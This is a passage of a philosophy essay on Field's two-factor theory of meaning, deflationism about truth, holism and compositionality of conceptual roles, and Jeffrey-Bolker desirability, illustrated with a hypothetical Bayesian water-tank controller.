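The earlier case of W and H ("the tank holds H2O") is enough for the other direction. The two sentences have the same truth condition, because water is H2O, but different roles, because a clear reading changes the credence in only one of them. Field builds truth conditions only from what words denote, so W's truth condition doesn't include a way of thinking about the liquid. A critic who adds one moves part of the role factor into the reference factor, but doesn't show that we can do without the role factor.

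Both arguments leave open whether conceptual role and reference are related. The evidence that led physicists to discover muons also shaped their credences about them, and on a causal theory of reference it helps to explain why "muon" applies to muons. A sentence's role and surroundings might together determine its reference, although its role alone doesn't.

### Truth as disquotation

In *Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content* (1994), Field defended an almost opposite view of truth. He reprinted that paper with the two earlier ones in his 2001 collection *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, and added postscripts giving his later views.

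Deflationists hold that there is very little to know about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quine's remark that to call the sentence "snow is white" true is to call snow white. Quine called the word "true" a device for disquotation because it cancels the quotation marks. *Against Disquotation*, by Heck, explains that Field calls a sentence and the claim that it is true "fully cognitively equivalent". Deflationists treat reference similarly, holding that "water" refers to water and that there is no deeper relation for a physicist or psychologist to find.

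The word "true" is still useful because it lets us generalise. *Field's Logic of Truth* (McGee 2010) gives the example "Everything the Pope says is true." Without the word, we would need an endless list: if the Pope says that snow is white, then snow is white; if he says that grass is green, then grass is green; and so on. This logical use doesn't require truth to be a property that explains anything.

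Field had allowed for this change in 1972, when he admitted that the case for reducing truth to something physical was only as good as the case for the notion's usefulness, and that its purposes needed a much closer look. According to Robert Koons's review of *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Field concluded in the first postscript that a physicalist has to give a physical account only of properties that cause or explain something, and that truth and reference do neither. That makes valence the wrong comparison, because valence helps to explain why potassium and sulphur combine as they do. If truth explains nothing, we don't need to find out what it consists in.

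Field then needs another way to do the two jobs he had given to truth. He uses computational role (how an agent's internal states interact and produce behaviour) and reliable correlations between those states and the world. For example, the engineer can learn from the controller's display because, around here, a figure of 0.82 for W goes with water in the tank about 82 per cent of the time. We can state that correlation without mentioning truth. We can also explain a successful refill by saying that the controller expected it to bring water, and it did. We need "true" only to say that many other agents succeed for the same sort of reason. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* argues along these lines against the earlier Field, and dismisses a physically reducible notion of truth as unnecessary for explanation.

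High credence in W correlates with H2O in the tank, but also with clear liquid in the tank and with liquid from the mains, so correlation alone doesn't determine what W refers to. The early Field needed a theory that would select one of the three as what W is about, whereas the later Field can report all three correlations without choosing among them.

Field didn't claim to have proved that this would always be enough. *Truth and disquotation* (Heck, 2005) quotes a passage in which he recommends deflationism as a "working hypothesis", because if it fails we will see more clearly where we need a stronger notion of truth. Heck rejects even this, and argues that we don't need a disquotational truth predicate and that the ordinary word "true" isn't one.

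### Objections to the later view

Heck thinks disquotation fails in two kinds of case. The first is a sentence whose truth depends on who says it. If Jones says "I am ill" and I remove the quotation marks, I get the claim that I am ill, when what matters is whether Jones is. Field's 1972 rules handled such sentences because they took into account what the speaker referred to. A disquotationalist has to translate Jones's words before applying "true" to them.

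In the other kind of case, we explain a failure by a false belief. Suppose someone moves the first controller to Twin Earth. It orders a refill, gets XYZ and stops. It seems natural to say that it failed because its belief about the refill was false. The later Field can say instead that it expected water and got XYZ, which is adequate as long as we can translate W. But we might watch an unfamiliar machine fail repeatedly and suspect that it has some false belief long before we can translate its internal states. The early Field could make sense of this suspicion without a translation. The later Field would have to describe the machine's states and their poor correlation with its surroundings, or say that some translation would give it a false belief.

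Koons objects that people can be reliable about one subject and not another, as when someone is an expert on Bronze Age Greece but unreliable about everything else. To describe such a person, he argues, we have to say what her beliefs refer to. Koons attributes this argument to Field's first paper, where it doesn't appear in that form, though the friend who knows snow when he sees it is an example of such a person. Koons complains that Field never answered the argument.

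His test case is someone who is reliable about Socrates, the teacher of Plato. A deflationist might try to express this without "refers" by saying that whenever our translation of one of her beliefs contains "teacher of Plato", things are as she believes. But she may know only about Socrates's early life and have no beliefs about Plato. It seems the deflationist can handle this example by picking out the beliefs whose translation contains "Socrates" or any other name that we know to be his. But this depends on our having translated her terms, which is a problem if her expertise concerns something for which we have no word. The controller doesn't raise this problem, because we can list its few variables and check each against the tank.

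Koons also argues that Field's replacement tacitly relies on reference, which Field wanted to avoid. We have to idealise to assign something a computational role, and Koons thinks this means identifying what the thing is for, which we can't separate from what it refers to. He cites the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the task a system performs from the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. Field's psychology includes only the procedure and the hardware, so it would miss what systems with different procedures have in common. This argument has some force. If a stray electrical pulse changes the controller's figure of 0.9 to 0.1, we can say either that its role for W has changed or that it has broken down, and the second description assumes we know how it ought to work. But we could learn that from an engineer's design for the program, even if the design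 didn't specify a liquid. So the idealisation may require some notion of correct working without requiring reference.

In 1972 Field had objected to lists that matched names with things, yet his own rules matched "and" and "not" with truth tables in the same way. Stalnaker and Scott Soames, among others, asked why he accepted one kind of list and not the other. Field accepted this criticism, which Koons describes, in the postscript and suggested that a logical word gets the simplest truth table that makes our deductive inferences valid. The role of "and", unlike that of "water", would then determine the word's contribution to truth conditions. Koons replies that we would first have to distinguish deductive inferences from others without already knowing what the logical words mean. For example, the controller that ruled out any mismatch between W and H on every coherent supposition infers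 "the tank holds H2O" from "the tank holds water" as confidently as it infers A from "A and B", although only the second inference is deductive.

McGee's worry is about logic. If a sentence and the claim that it is true are interchangeable everywhere, the liar sentence, which amounts to "this sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction in classical logic. Field's *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008) keeps the interchange and gives up some classical logic for sentences that contain "true". McGee would rather keep classical logic. He suspects that the young Field would have agreed, since Field then thought of truth as a scientific notion, and scientists use classical mathematics.

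McGee also offers a proof that wherever Field's logic fails to establish something that classical logic proves, we can show by ordinary mathematics that the classical result holds. Field replies that some theories can't prove all such claims, because a theory that did would prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can do that. McGee answers that Field's examples are theories that restrict mathematical induction, which the proof requires.

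The controller has no word for "true", so most of this dispute doesn't affect it. But Field also considers giving up classical logic for vague words, and almost every word outside mathematics is vague. McGee points out that it is vague who lives in California, yet demographers assume that the total population is the Latino population plus the non-Latino population. Field's account of vagueness drops a similar assumption, because it lets the credences in W and not-W sum to less than 1 when the tank has only a film of damp on the bottom.

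### What the two views imply about the controller's goal

On Field's early view, a physical relation between the controller and its surroundings, beyond its credences and utilities, makes W refer to H2O or to something else. The engineers could be mistaken about what W refers to, as speakers in 1750 could be mistaken about whether a sample was water. If W refers to H2O, the controller we move to Twin Earth fails to meet its goal when its tank fills with XYZ, even if no one ever finds out.

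In his early work, Field also held that if we had good reason to think no physical relation could serve as reference, we should stop talking about reference. It would then make no sense to ask which liquid the controller's goal is directed at. But he allowed that an approximate physical account might be enough, as it is for valence. Such an account might leave a few candidates for what a word refers to, with nothing to settle which is correct, and in other early work Field described words as partially denoting each of several things.

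On the later view, "its goal concerns water" reports how we translate the controller. McGee describes this notion of truth as frankly egocentric, because each of us applies "true" to our own sentences first and to anyone else's by translation. We translate W as "the tank holds water" because the controller uses W much as we use that sentence, and because a high credence in W correlates with water in the tanks around here. The copy on Twin Earth uses W just as the first controller does, but its credences correlate with XYZ, so the two considerations favor different translations. We could translate its W as "the tank holds XYZ", or use a broader phrase for both machines, such as "the tank holds clear liquid from the mains". Once we have described the role and the correlations, no further fact makes one translation correct.

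We still can't say anything we like about the goal, because the role and the correlations are ordinary physical facts, and some translations fit them very badly. On both views, the controller that we move to Twin Earth will order XYZ and accept a clear reading. The views also agree about what is in the tank. An engineer who wants H2O there can test for it with a probe, and on either view she will have to change the machine if she finds XYZ. The views differ over whether the machine has missed its own target as well as hers.

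## Comparing roles between agents and over time

On Field's later view, we say what the controller's goal is about by translating W, and a good translation pairs W with an English sentence that we use in much the same way. So we have to compare the roles of sentences in different agents. The 1977 definition only compares one thinker's sentences at one time, but we can extend it by looking for a translation that keeps every conditional probability the same.

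### Matching one agent's sentences with another's

Suppose a translation f gives each sentence A of the first agent a counterpart f(A) in the second agent's language, and between them the counterparts cover everything the second agent can express. The translation is a structure-preserving map if it meets two conditions:

1. It keeps logical form, so that f(not-A) is not-f(A), and f(A and B) is f(A) and f(B).
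2. It keeps conditional credences, so that the first agent's P(A|S) equals the second agent's P(f(A)|f(S)) for all sentences A and S.

If a map f preserves structure, we can then say that A has the same role for the first agent as f(A) has for the second. The controller and its copy on Twin Earth meet this condition, because we can pair W with W and C with C. The controller and a machine that calls W "variable 17" also meet it.

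Suppose another engineer builds the same controller but expects more silt, and sets P(C|W) at 0.85 instead of 0.9. The first controller's credences in the four combinations of contents and reading are 0.45, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The second controller's are 0.425, 0.075, 0.10 and 0.40. A translation that preserves "and" and "not" must pair these combinations one to one, with equal credences in each pair. Nothing in the second list matches 0.45, so no translation works. If both controllers also have the sentence K, about the fair coin, each combination splits into two equal halves and the lists still don't match. The slight difference in how they allow for silt therefore gives even their sentences about the coin different roles.

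The translation that pairs each word with itself fails if there is any difference of opinion. Another translation could succeed only if the two lists of conditional probabilities happened to contain the same numbers in a different order, which is unlikely in a large language.

### Tigers and rattling snakes

Philosophers call this the problem of collateral information. In Block's example, you are ready to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I am not. We seem to have the same concept of a tiger but disagree about tigers. But if I didn't infer "animal" from "tiger", you might wonder whether I had the concept at all. A theory of roles should either explain why one difference matters more than the other or accept that both change the role. Field's definition doesn't distinguish between them, since each is a difference in a conditional credence.

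Field avoided the problem of comparing roles between agents by restricting his definition to a single person. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, adds that Field was offering an account of sameness of meaning, not of meaning itself, so the theory doesn't have to assign a role that two people could share. The restriction is consistent, but the two-factor theory was supposed to explain why Block and his twin both jump into their pools, and that explanation requires a shared role. Under the extended definition, exact duplicates share a role, but ordinary people don't, because they never agree about everything.

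We might try to keep only part of the role, traditionally the analytic inferences, which hold because of what the words mean, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "male". Quine persuaded many philosophers that no principled line separates these from the rest. Block argues that even with such a line, too few inferences would be left to distinguish "cat" from "dog". Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, just as dogs are animals and grown-up puppies, so the two words have the same role if we look only at the pattern of inferences and ignore which words appear in it.

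*Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) mentions two other choices. Christopher Peacocke proposes keeping the inferences that a thinker finds "primitively compelling", together with those they generate, and Paul Horwich proposes keeping the regularities that explain all the others. Horwich's proposal applies naturally to the controller, because three numbers generate its whole table. We could treat P(C|W) and P(C|not-W) as fixing the role of W, and P(W) as just an opinion about this tank. Two controllers that started with different credences in W would then share a concept. But the figure of 0.9 also reflects an opinion, about how often silt clouds the water, and we have no better reason to count it as part of meaning than to count "dangerous" as part of meaning.

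If we keep the whole role, disagreement becomes hard to describe. Suppose I infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and you don't. Our words then have different roles, so if meaning is only role, the sentence I accept doesn't mean the same as the sentence you reject. A two-factor theorist can answer that we disagree because our sentences have the same truth condition. Block applies this to a person who first asserts and later denies that toads cause warts. The roles of her words have changed, but she is denying the same thing she once asserted, because the reference factor has stayed the same. The two controllers likewise disagree about W if we connect them to the same tank and one reports 0.82 and the other 0.81.

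This answer works only if we already know the reference factor. If we are still trying to find out what an unfamiliar machine's W is about, we can't use W's truth condition to decide whether the machine shares our concept.

### Similar roles

Block suggests replacing "same" and "different" with a scale of similarity in many dimensions. He compares this to the step from belief to degrees of belief, which removed several puzzles. For example, an author may believe each of the 300 statements in her book and still believe that the book contains a mistake, which looks inconsistent if belief is all or nothing. If her credence in each statement is 0.99 and she treats the statements as independent, her credence that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she is right to expect a mistake.

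For a given translation, we can easily measure how similar two agents are by taking the largest gap between their conditional credences. For the two controllers, this gap occurs when we suppose that the reading is misleading, which means either cloudy water or something else that looks clear. The first controller then has credence 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, in W, and the second has 0.075/0.175, or 0.43. The gap of about 0.10 is larger than the 0.05 difference the engineer put in, but still small, and the machines behave alike in ordinary use.

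A different measure would give less weight to unlikely suppositions. Suppose two controllers each have credence of one in a million in M, "the mains deliver XYZ". Supposing M, one has credence 0.9 in W and the other has 0. If we measure difference by the largest gap, which is at least 0.9, they have very different concepts of water. If we instead weight each gap by the credence in the supposition, this difference counts for about a millionth. The weighted measure is better for predicting what the machines will do here, and the unweighted one is better for predicting what they would do if they learned that M was true. How similar two roles are therefore depends on what the comparison is for.

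Similarity also differs from sameness in that it isn't transitive. Suppose we treat roles as the same whenever the largest gap between their conditional probabilities is 0.10 or less. A controller that sets P(C|W) at 0.90 then has the same concept as one that sets it at 0.85, which has the same concept as one that sets it at 0.80. But the largest gap between the first and last controllers is about 0.17, so they have different concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore suspect that whatever is wrong with sameness of meaning is equally wrong with similarity. One reason to agree is that we can compare two agents' numbers only after deciding which of their sentences correspond. We could try every translation for a small machine and choose the closest, but nobody could carry out that search for a person.

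Fodor argued in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* that roles this fine-grained would ruin psychology, because if no two people share a belief, a law about everyone with a certain belief applies to one person at most. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, replies that such a law could cover a group of similar states. Fodor had an objection to this. Suppose two baseball fans agree that Shawon Dunston should start at shortstop in the All-Star game, but only one thinks it relevant that he plays most of his games on natural grass. If one of them has exactly that belief and the other only "more or less" has it, which one has it exactly? Senor answers that neither has a better claim, because the everyday belief about Dunston is the group of similar states, and each fan is in one of them.

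Senor also points out that many psychological laws don't mention a particular belief. His example is that if you want P, and think you won't get P without Q, you will tend to try to bring about Q. Experiments on reasoning produce findings of this kind too. In one well-known task, 96 per cent of subjects failed to make a simple inference of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P", and psychologists can report that people find this form hard whatever P and Q are. The rule that our controllers choose the action with the higher expected utility is equally general, and it holds for two machines whose sentences have no role in common. Where the subject matter does count, as in the law that eating peanuts makes people want more peanuts, Senor thinks the law can specify beliefs by their truth conditions and desires by the conditions that would satisfy them, which again uses the reference factor.

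So we can explain behaviour without assuming that different agents share exactly the same roles. But we can't use these general laws to determine whether two agents have the same goal. For that we need either similar roles or the same reference.

### What happens when an agent learns

An agent's opinions also change over time. To see how learning affects its roles, we can give the original controller a second sensor, which warms the tank's contents slightly and measures how fast the temperature rises. T is the sentence "the heat sensor reads slow". The controller's credence in T is 0.8 given that the tank holds water and 0.1 given that it doesn't. Given what the tank holds, the two sensors' readings are independent.

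Before any reading, the controller's credence in W supposing T is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. After a clear reading it is 0.97. We can get the second figure from the original credences:

P(W|C and T) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.36/0.37, or about 0.97.

The controller had this conditional credence before it observed anything. An agent's *prior* is its credence function before any observation. If the agent has changed its credences only by conditionalizing on its observations, its current credence in A supposing S is its prior credence in A supposing both S and everything it has observed.

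| Observed so far | Current credence in W | Current credence in W supposing T | Prior credence in W supposing C and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Clear reading | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cloudy reading | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If we define roles by current credences, the role of W changes with every informative reading. The ratio formula can also give two sentences the same role when they previously had different ones. Before the clear reading, W and "W and C" have different roles, because the controller's credence in the second given the first is only 0.9. Afterwards it is certain of C, so the two have the same role. Block (1998) reports in *Holism* that some holists accept that there is no real difference between changing one's meanings and changing one's beliefs. On this view, the role of the sentence a machine is trying to make true would change whenever the machine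 checked its progress.

If we define roles by the prior, they stay the same over time, so W and "W and C" never come to have the same role. Controllers with the same factory settings share all their roles, even if their tanks and histories of readings differ. We can also separate meaning from opinion, because the prior gives the roles, and the observations explain why two machines with the same roles now have different credences. This is most of what we wanted in the tiger case, as long as you and I differ only in what we have observed.

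Comparing agents by their priors, though, can make their roles differ when they agree about almost everything. Suppose a controller starts with a credence of 0.2 in W instead of 0.5, and both machines then take ten clear readings from sensors that err independently. Each reading multiplies the odds on water by 4.5, so both end up with a credence in W above 0.99999. But their priors still differ, so W has different roles for them.

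A more serious problem is that the prior may no longer be inside the agent. Suppose one controller starts at 0.5, takes a clear reading and overwrites its old table with a new one. Another leaves the factory with the table that the first now has. The two machines are now duplicates, but they have different priors. Narrow content has to be the same for all duplicates, so a role defined by the prior would not be narrow. It would depend on the machine's history even though nothing in the machine records that history. An engineer could avoid this by having the controller store its original settings and a log of its readings, but people have no such store. It is also unclear whether people have priors at all, since nobody is born with credences about muons.

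### Changing one's mind

Learning can also lead an agent to reverse a decision. Suppose the controller takes a clear reading, has a credence of 0.82 in W and leaves the tank alone. The heat sensor then reads fast, which is evidence against water. The controller's credence in W falls to 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and it orders a refill because refilling has an expected utility of 0.75.

This reversal supports Block's reply to Harman that, for a Bayesian, a change of mind is a change in credence, because the fall in credence changes what the controller does. But if current credences define roles, the sentence the controller was confident of after the first reading has a different role when the controller doubts it after the second. Harman could then say that the controller has changed the subject. If the prior defines roles, the sentence keeps the same role and the controller has lost confidence in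 it, which is a better description of a change of mind.

Block's own objection, that conditionalization can't produce new hypotheses, is harder to answer. Suppose an engineer realises that the tank might contain a clear coolant that warms as slowly as water. The controller has no sentence for this, so she adds one. She moves 0.1 of the controller's 0.5 credence in not-W to coolant and gives coolant the same sensor figures as water. The other contents keep the remaining 0.4 and their old sensor figures. The credence in W given both a clear reading and a slow one then falls from 0.97 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.072 + 0.008), or about 0.82, without any new observation.

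If the prior defines roles, W's role has changed. Yet this looks like ordinary learning, in which someone points out a possibility you had overlooked and you become less sure. The engineer could have avoided the change by including coolant from the start, but nobody can list every possibility in advance. She could reserve some credence for "something else", but she would still have to guess how it would affect the sensors.

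Sometimes a new theory seems to change what words mean. Block mentions Thomas Kuhn's observation that modern scientists can't understand the phlogiston theory, an eighteenth-century account of burning, without learning some of its old vocabulary. Chemists of that period used "principle" in a way that matches no term of modern physics. The chemists who gave up the theory seem to have given up some concepts too. The prior implies that they did, but it implies the same about the coolant, where a change of concepts is much less plausible. A scale of similarity would help here, because the engineer's change affects only some of W's conditional credences, whereas the chemists replaced most of a vocabulary.

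So the prior keeps roles stable for an agent that has a fixed list of hypotheses and learns only by conditionalizing. The controller is like this until someone reprograms it. When an agent thinks of new possibilities, we can compare its roles before and after only by how similar they are.

### Brown cows

Even for a single agent at a single time, roles may be the wrong kind of thing to be meanings. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore argue that meanings combine in a way that roles don't. If you understand "brown", "cow" and the grammar, you understand "brown cow", even if you have never come across the phrase. A language is compositional when the meanings of its complex expressions depend only on the meanings of their parts and how the parts are put together. Compositionality would explain how people can understand endlessly many new sentences, and why anyone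 who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Suppose you believe that brown cows are dangerous. You will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. This inference is part of the role of "brown cow", so the phrase's role seems to depend on what you happen to believe about brown cows as well as on the roles of the two words. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if meanings are compositional and roles aren't, meanings can't be roles. We could count only analytic inferences as part of meaning, but this requires the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. It also risks circularity, since analytic inferences are the ones that meaning guarantees.

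They apply the argument to Field directly. For example, two farmers might be wondering about something in the next field. Each has credence 0.5 that it is brown and 0.5 that it is a cow, and treats the two as independent, so each of the four combinations has credence 0.25. The farmers differ over what would be dangerous.

| What it is | First farmer's credence that it is dangerous | Second farmer's credence that it is dangerous |
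|---|---|---|
| A brown cow | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Brown but not a cow | 0.1 | 0 |
| A cow but not brown | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Given only that the thing is brown, the second farmer averages 0.2 and 0 to get 0.1, the same as the first farmer. The same is true given only that it is a cow. But the second farmer thinks a brown cow is twice as likely to be dangerous as the first does. So the farmers' credences about brown things and about cows don't determine their credences about brown cows.

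Block replies that Fodor and Lepore consider too little of a sentence's role, which includes a probability for every supposition. On the supposition that the thing is a dangerous cow, the first farmer gives "it is brown" a probability of 0.5, while the second gives it 1 because he thinks that only brown cows are dangerous. So "it is brown" has different roles for the two farmers, and the example doesn't show that a whole can differ in role when its parts have the same roles.

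No such case is possible for "and", as we can see from the product rule among Stalnaker's axioms:

P(brown and cow|S) = P(cow|S) × P(brown|cow and S).

The first number on the right belongs to the role of "it is a cow", and the second to the role of "it is brown", so the two roles together determine the role of "it is brown and it is a cow" on every supposition S. If S is "it is dangerous", the probability is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second farmer and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first.

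Block calls this "hyper-compositionality", because the role of each word contains everything the thinker believes about the combination. McCullagh (2003), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, shows how to do something similar without probabilities by writing "dangerous, if brown" into the role of "cow". We could equally write "dangerous, if a cow" into the role of "brown". McCullagh doesn't think the choice matters, just as logicians can derive the same theorems from different axioms. Likewise, we can exchange "brown" and "cow" on the right-hand side of the product rule and get the same answer.

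Fodor and Lepore can object that this makes composition trivial. If someone has to know what she thinks about brown cows before "brown" has its full role, the role of "brown" can't explain how she understands "brown cow" for the first time. Block accepts that his reply doesn't explain this. He distinguishes the claim that the roles of the parts determine the role of the whole from a psychological theory of how people represent and combine meanings, and says we need such a theory to explain our grasp of new sentences. We have one for the controller. The controller stores a few numbers from which it can calculate its credence in each basic combination, and it gets its credence in any new sentence about the tank by adding up its credences in the combinations where the sentence is true. So the stored numbers and the rules of probability explain how it handles new sentences, and the roles of its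 sentences result from the calculation.

They also object that if "dangerous" belongs to the meaning of "rattling snake", the sentence "rattling snakes are dangerous" becomes true by definition. Block answers that a role inside the head isn't true or false until the surroundings give it a reference. In an example he takes from Stephen White, people on another planet have very little water, and most of what they call "liquid" is slippery grains of solid. They infer "liquid" from "water" as we do, but what they say is false. Similarly, a controller might be certain that a refill brings water, and this certainty would be part of W's role, but the controller could still be wrong about the mains.

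Finally, Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can combine composition with a scale of similarity, and ask what it would mean for a person to "sort of" understand a new sentence. For "and", the product rule provides an answer. Suppose two agents' credences in "it is brown" never differ by more than 0.01 on any supposition, and the same is true of "it is a cow". Then their credences in the conjunction never differ by more than 0.02, because the gap between two products of numbers from 0 to 1 is at most the sum of the gaps between the factors. So if the parts have similar roles for both agents, the conjunction does too, though many small gaps can add up in a long sentence. This result requires the strict measure of similarity, which counts unlikely suppositions in full. The product rule uses the credence in "brown" supposing "cow and S", and if the agents think "cow and S" is very unlikely, a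 weighted measure could give little weight to a large difference there.

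## From credences to goals: what utility adds to the role factor

The controller's conditional credences determine the role of W in its reasoning, but we can't learn from them that its goal is to make W true. Suppose an engineer builds a second controller with the same conditional credences about the tank and the sensor but the opposite preference, so that its utility is 1 if the tank doesn't hold water and 0 if it does. Before any reading, the first controller orders a refill. The second never orders one, because a refill has an expected utility of 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 for it.

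The credences alone don't distinguish the two goals, even though one machine's goal sentence is W, the other's is not-W, and these sentences have different roles. We know which sentence to look up only because we already know each machine's goal. Adding credences about the machines' own actions wouldn't help. The first machine might expect to refill, but so might a machine whose goals don't involve water and whose refill valve runs on a timer.

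Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about interpreting AI systems from the inside. If we find that a system represents an earthquake, we still need to know whether it believes that one has happened or has one as a goal. Credence and utility are different attitudes that a system can take to the same proposition.

Credences can therefore supply the roles of the concepts in which a goal is stated, such as "tank" and "water", but neither credences nor utilities are enough alone. If we knew only that a machine assigned a utility of 1 to "variable 17", we would have no idea what it would do. The role factor of the goal has to include both credences and utilities, and we need a theory of how they fit together.

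### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which the same propositions have both a credence and a desirability. Suppose A could be true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which must hold if A does. The desirability of A is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given A:

des(A) = P(A₁|A) × des(A₁) + P(A₂|A) × des(A₂) + …

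In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) describes a swim with friends during which the swimmer might get cramp. If a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10, a swim with cramp has a desirability of −30, and the chance of cramp is 0.1, then the swim has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. Someone more worried about cramp would give the swim a lower number, even if she liked swimming just as much.

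We can calculate the controller's desirabilities in the same way, leaving refills aside for now. The table compares it with another machine that has the same credences but has the goal of getting a clear reading, with a utility of 1 for C and 0 for not-C.

| Sentence | Credence | Desirability if the goal is water | Desirability if the goal is a clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 1 | 0.90 |
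| Not-W | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Not-C | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |
| W and not-C | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Not-W and C | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| W or not-W | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that Jeffrey interprets a proposition's desirability as its news value, or how pleased the agent would be to learn that it was true. A tautology such as "W or not-W" is no news, so anything ranked above it is good news. For the original controller, a clear reading is good news because it is a sign of water.

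Both machines prefer W to not-W and C to not-C. To find out which one wants water for its own sake, we have to separate water from the clear reading. If we suppose that the tank holds water, the original controller is indifferent to the reading, since "W and C" and "W and not-C" both have a desirability of 1. The other machine is indifferent to whether the tank holds water if we suppose a clear reading.

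The same test works for a means. Let R be "the controller orders a refill", and let W now concern the tank after any refill. R has a desirability of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.2) = 0.75, while leaving the tank alone has 0.5. But if we suppose the tank will hold water either way, refilling has a desirability of 0.8 and not refilling has 1. So the controller wants the refill only for the water it is likely to bring.

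Whether an agent values something for itself depends on the distinctions the agent can make. The swim had a basic value only until we mentioned cramp, and we could divide swimming with cramp again by mentioning drowning. In Jeffrey's theory, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed it, every possibility can be divided like this, so no proposition has a desirability that is independent of the agent's credences. The controller's list of possibilities is short and finite only because its engineer didn't divide them further.

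Jeffrey's theory has a well-known problem because an act can raise the probability of what the agent wants by being a sign of it rather than a means to it. Suppose warmth from water in the tank tends to make the controller switch on a light, so that the controller's credence in W is 0.8 given that it switches on the light and 0.2 given that it doesn't. Switching on the light then has the higher desirability. But the light has no effect on the tank, so it would be odd to switch it on to get water. Broome discusses the same problem with twins in a prisoners' dilemma, where cooperating is good evidence that your twin will cooperate but doesn't cause your twin to do so. Broome concludes that the theory is better as an account of how good some news would be than as a guide to action.

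Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the dispute is over which suppositions to use in evaluating actions, not over what is valuable. An agent choosing an action should suppose that it makes the action happen and ask what would follow. If that is right, a goal's role factor has to include the agent's credences about what its actions cause. The controller's world model already has one such credence, the 0.95 for a refill.

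Joyce also points out that if conditional credence is a ratio, an agent certain to refill the tank has no credence conditional on not refilling it, and so can't say how good it would have been to leave it alone. He uses Popper functions to make the rejected action's desirability well defined.

### Different credences with the same preferences

If the role factor is a pair of credences and desirabilities, and an agent's preferences determined that pair, we could work out the role factor from the choices the agent makes or would make. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) gives theorems on when such a pair exists and how far the preferences determine it.

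Preferences do reveal something about credences. Suppose A and B are equally desirable and can't both be true, and a third proposition, D, is better than either and incompatible with both. If A and B are equally probable, "A or D" will be exactly as desirable as "B or D". If A is more probable than B, "A or D" will be less desirable, because A gets more weight in the average than B does. This test only works for equally desirable propositions, so it can't compare the credence in something good with the credence in something bad.

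That leaves room for different pairs. Set the desirability of the tautology at 0, and choose a number c such that 1 + c × des(A) is positive for every proposition A that the agent hasn't ruled out. We can then define a new pair:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A))

des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + c × des(A))

We can also multiply all the new desirabilities by any positive number, which only changes the unit. Here is an example with c = 1/2.

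| Proposition | P | des | P × des | P′ | des′ | P′ × des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| X or not-X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not-X | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Both pairs rank X first, the tautology second and not-X last. In each pair, the credence-weighted average of the desirabilities of X and not-X is 0. The average stays 0 in general because the new credences still obey the probability axioms and each product of credence and desirability stays the same. The ranking doesn't change because des/(1 + c × des) increases with des as long as the denominator is positive. In this example c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the credence in X can be any number between 0 and 1.

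The same thing happens with the original controller. We subtract 0.5 from each of its desirabilities to put its tautology at 0, which leaves W at 0.5 and not-W at −0.5. With c = 1, its credence in W goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and its credence in W given a clear reading goes from 0.82 to 0.93. The new pair also reverses the order of W and C, making W more likely, because the credence in C rises only from 0.55 to about 0.73.

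The transformation leaves some credences unchanged. The sentence K about the fair coin keeps its credence of 0.5, because the controller is indifferent to the coin. P(C|W) stays at 0.9 and P(C|not-W) at 0.2, because the reading makes no difference to desirability given what the tank holds. Field's 1977 relation also stays the same on the ratio definition, since it depends only on which credences are zero, and the transformation doesn't change that. So whichever pair we choose, the same sentences share a role within an agent. But the ranking leaves open the conditional credences we would need to compare roles between agents.

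By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, these transformed pairs are the only alternatives under his conditions. One condition is that possibilities can be divided endlessly, so there may be further alternatives for an agent with only a short list of possibilities. According to Broome, Jeffrey's theory fixes less than its rivals because it uses fewer preferences. In other theories, agents must rank gambles such as "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads", although no coin can control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition always keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

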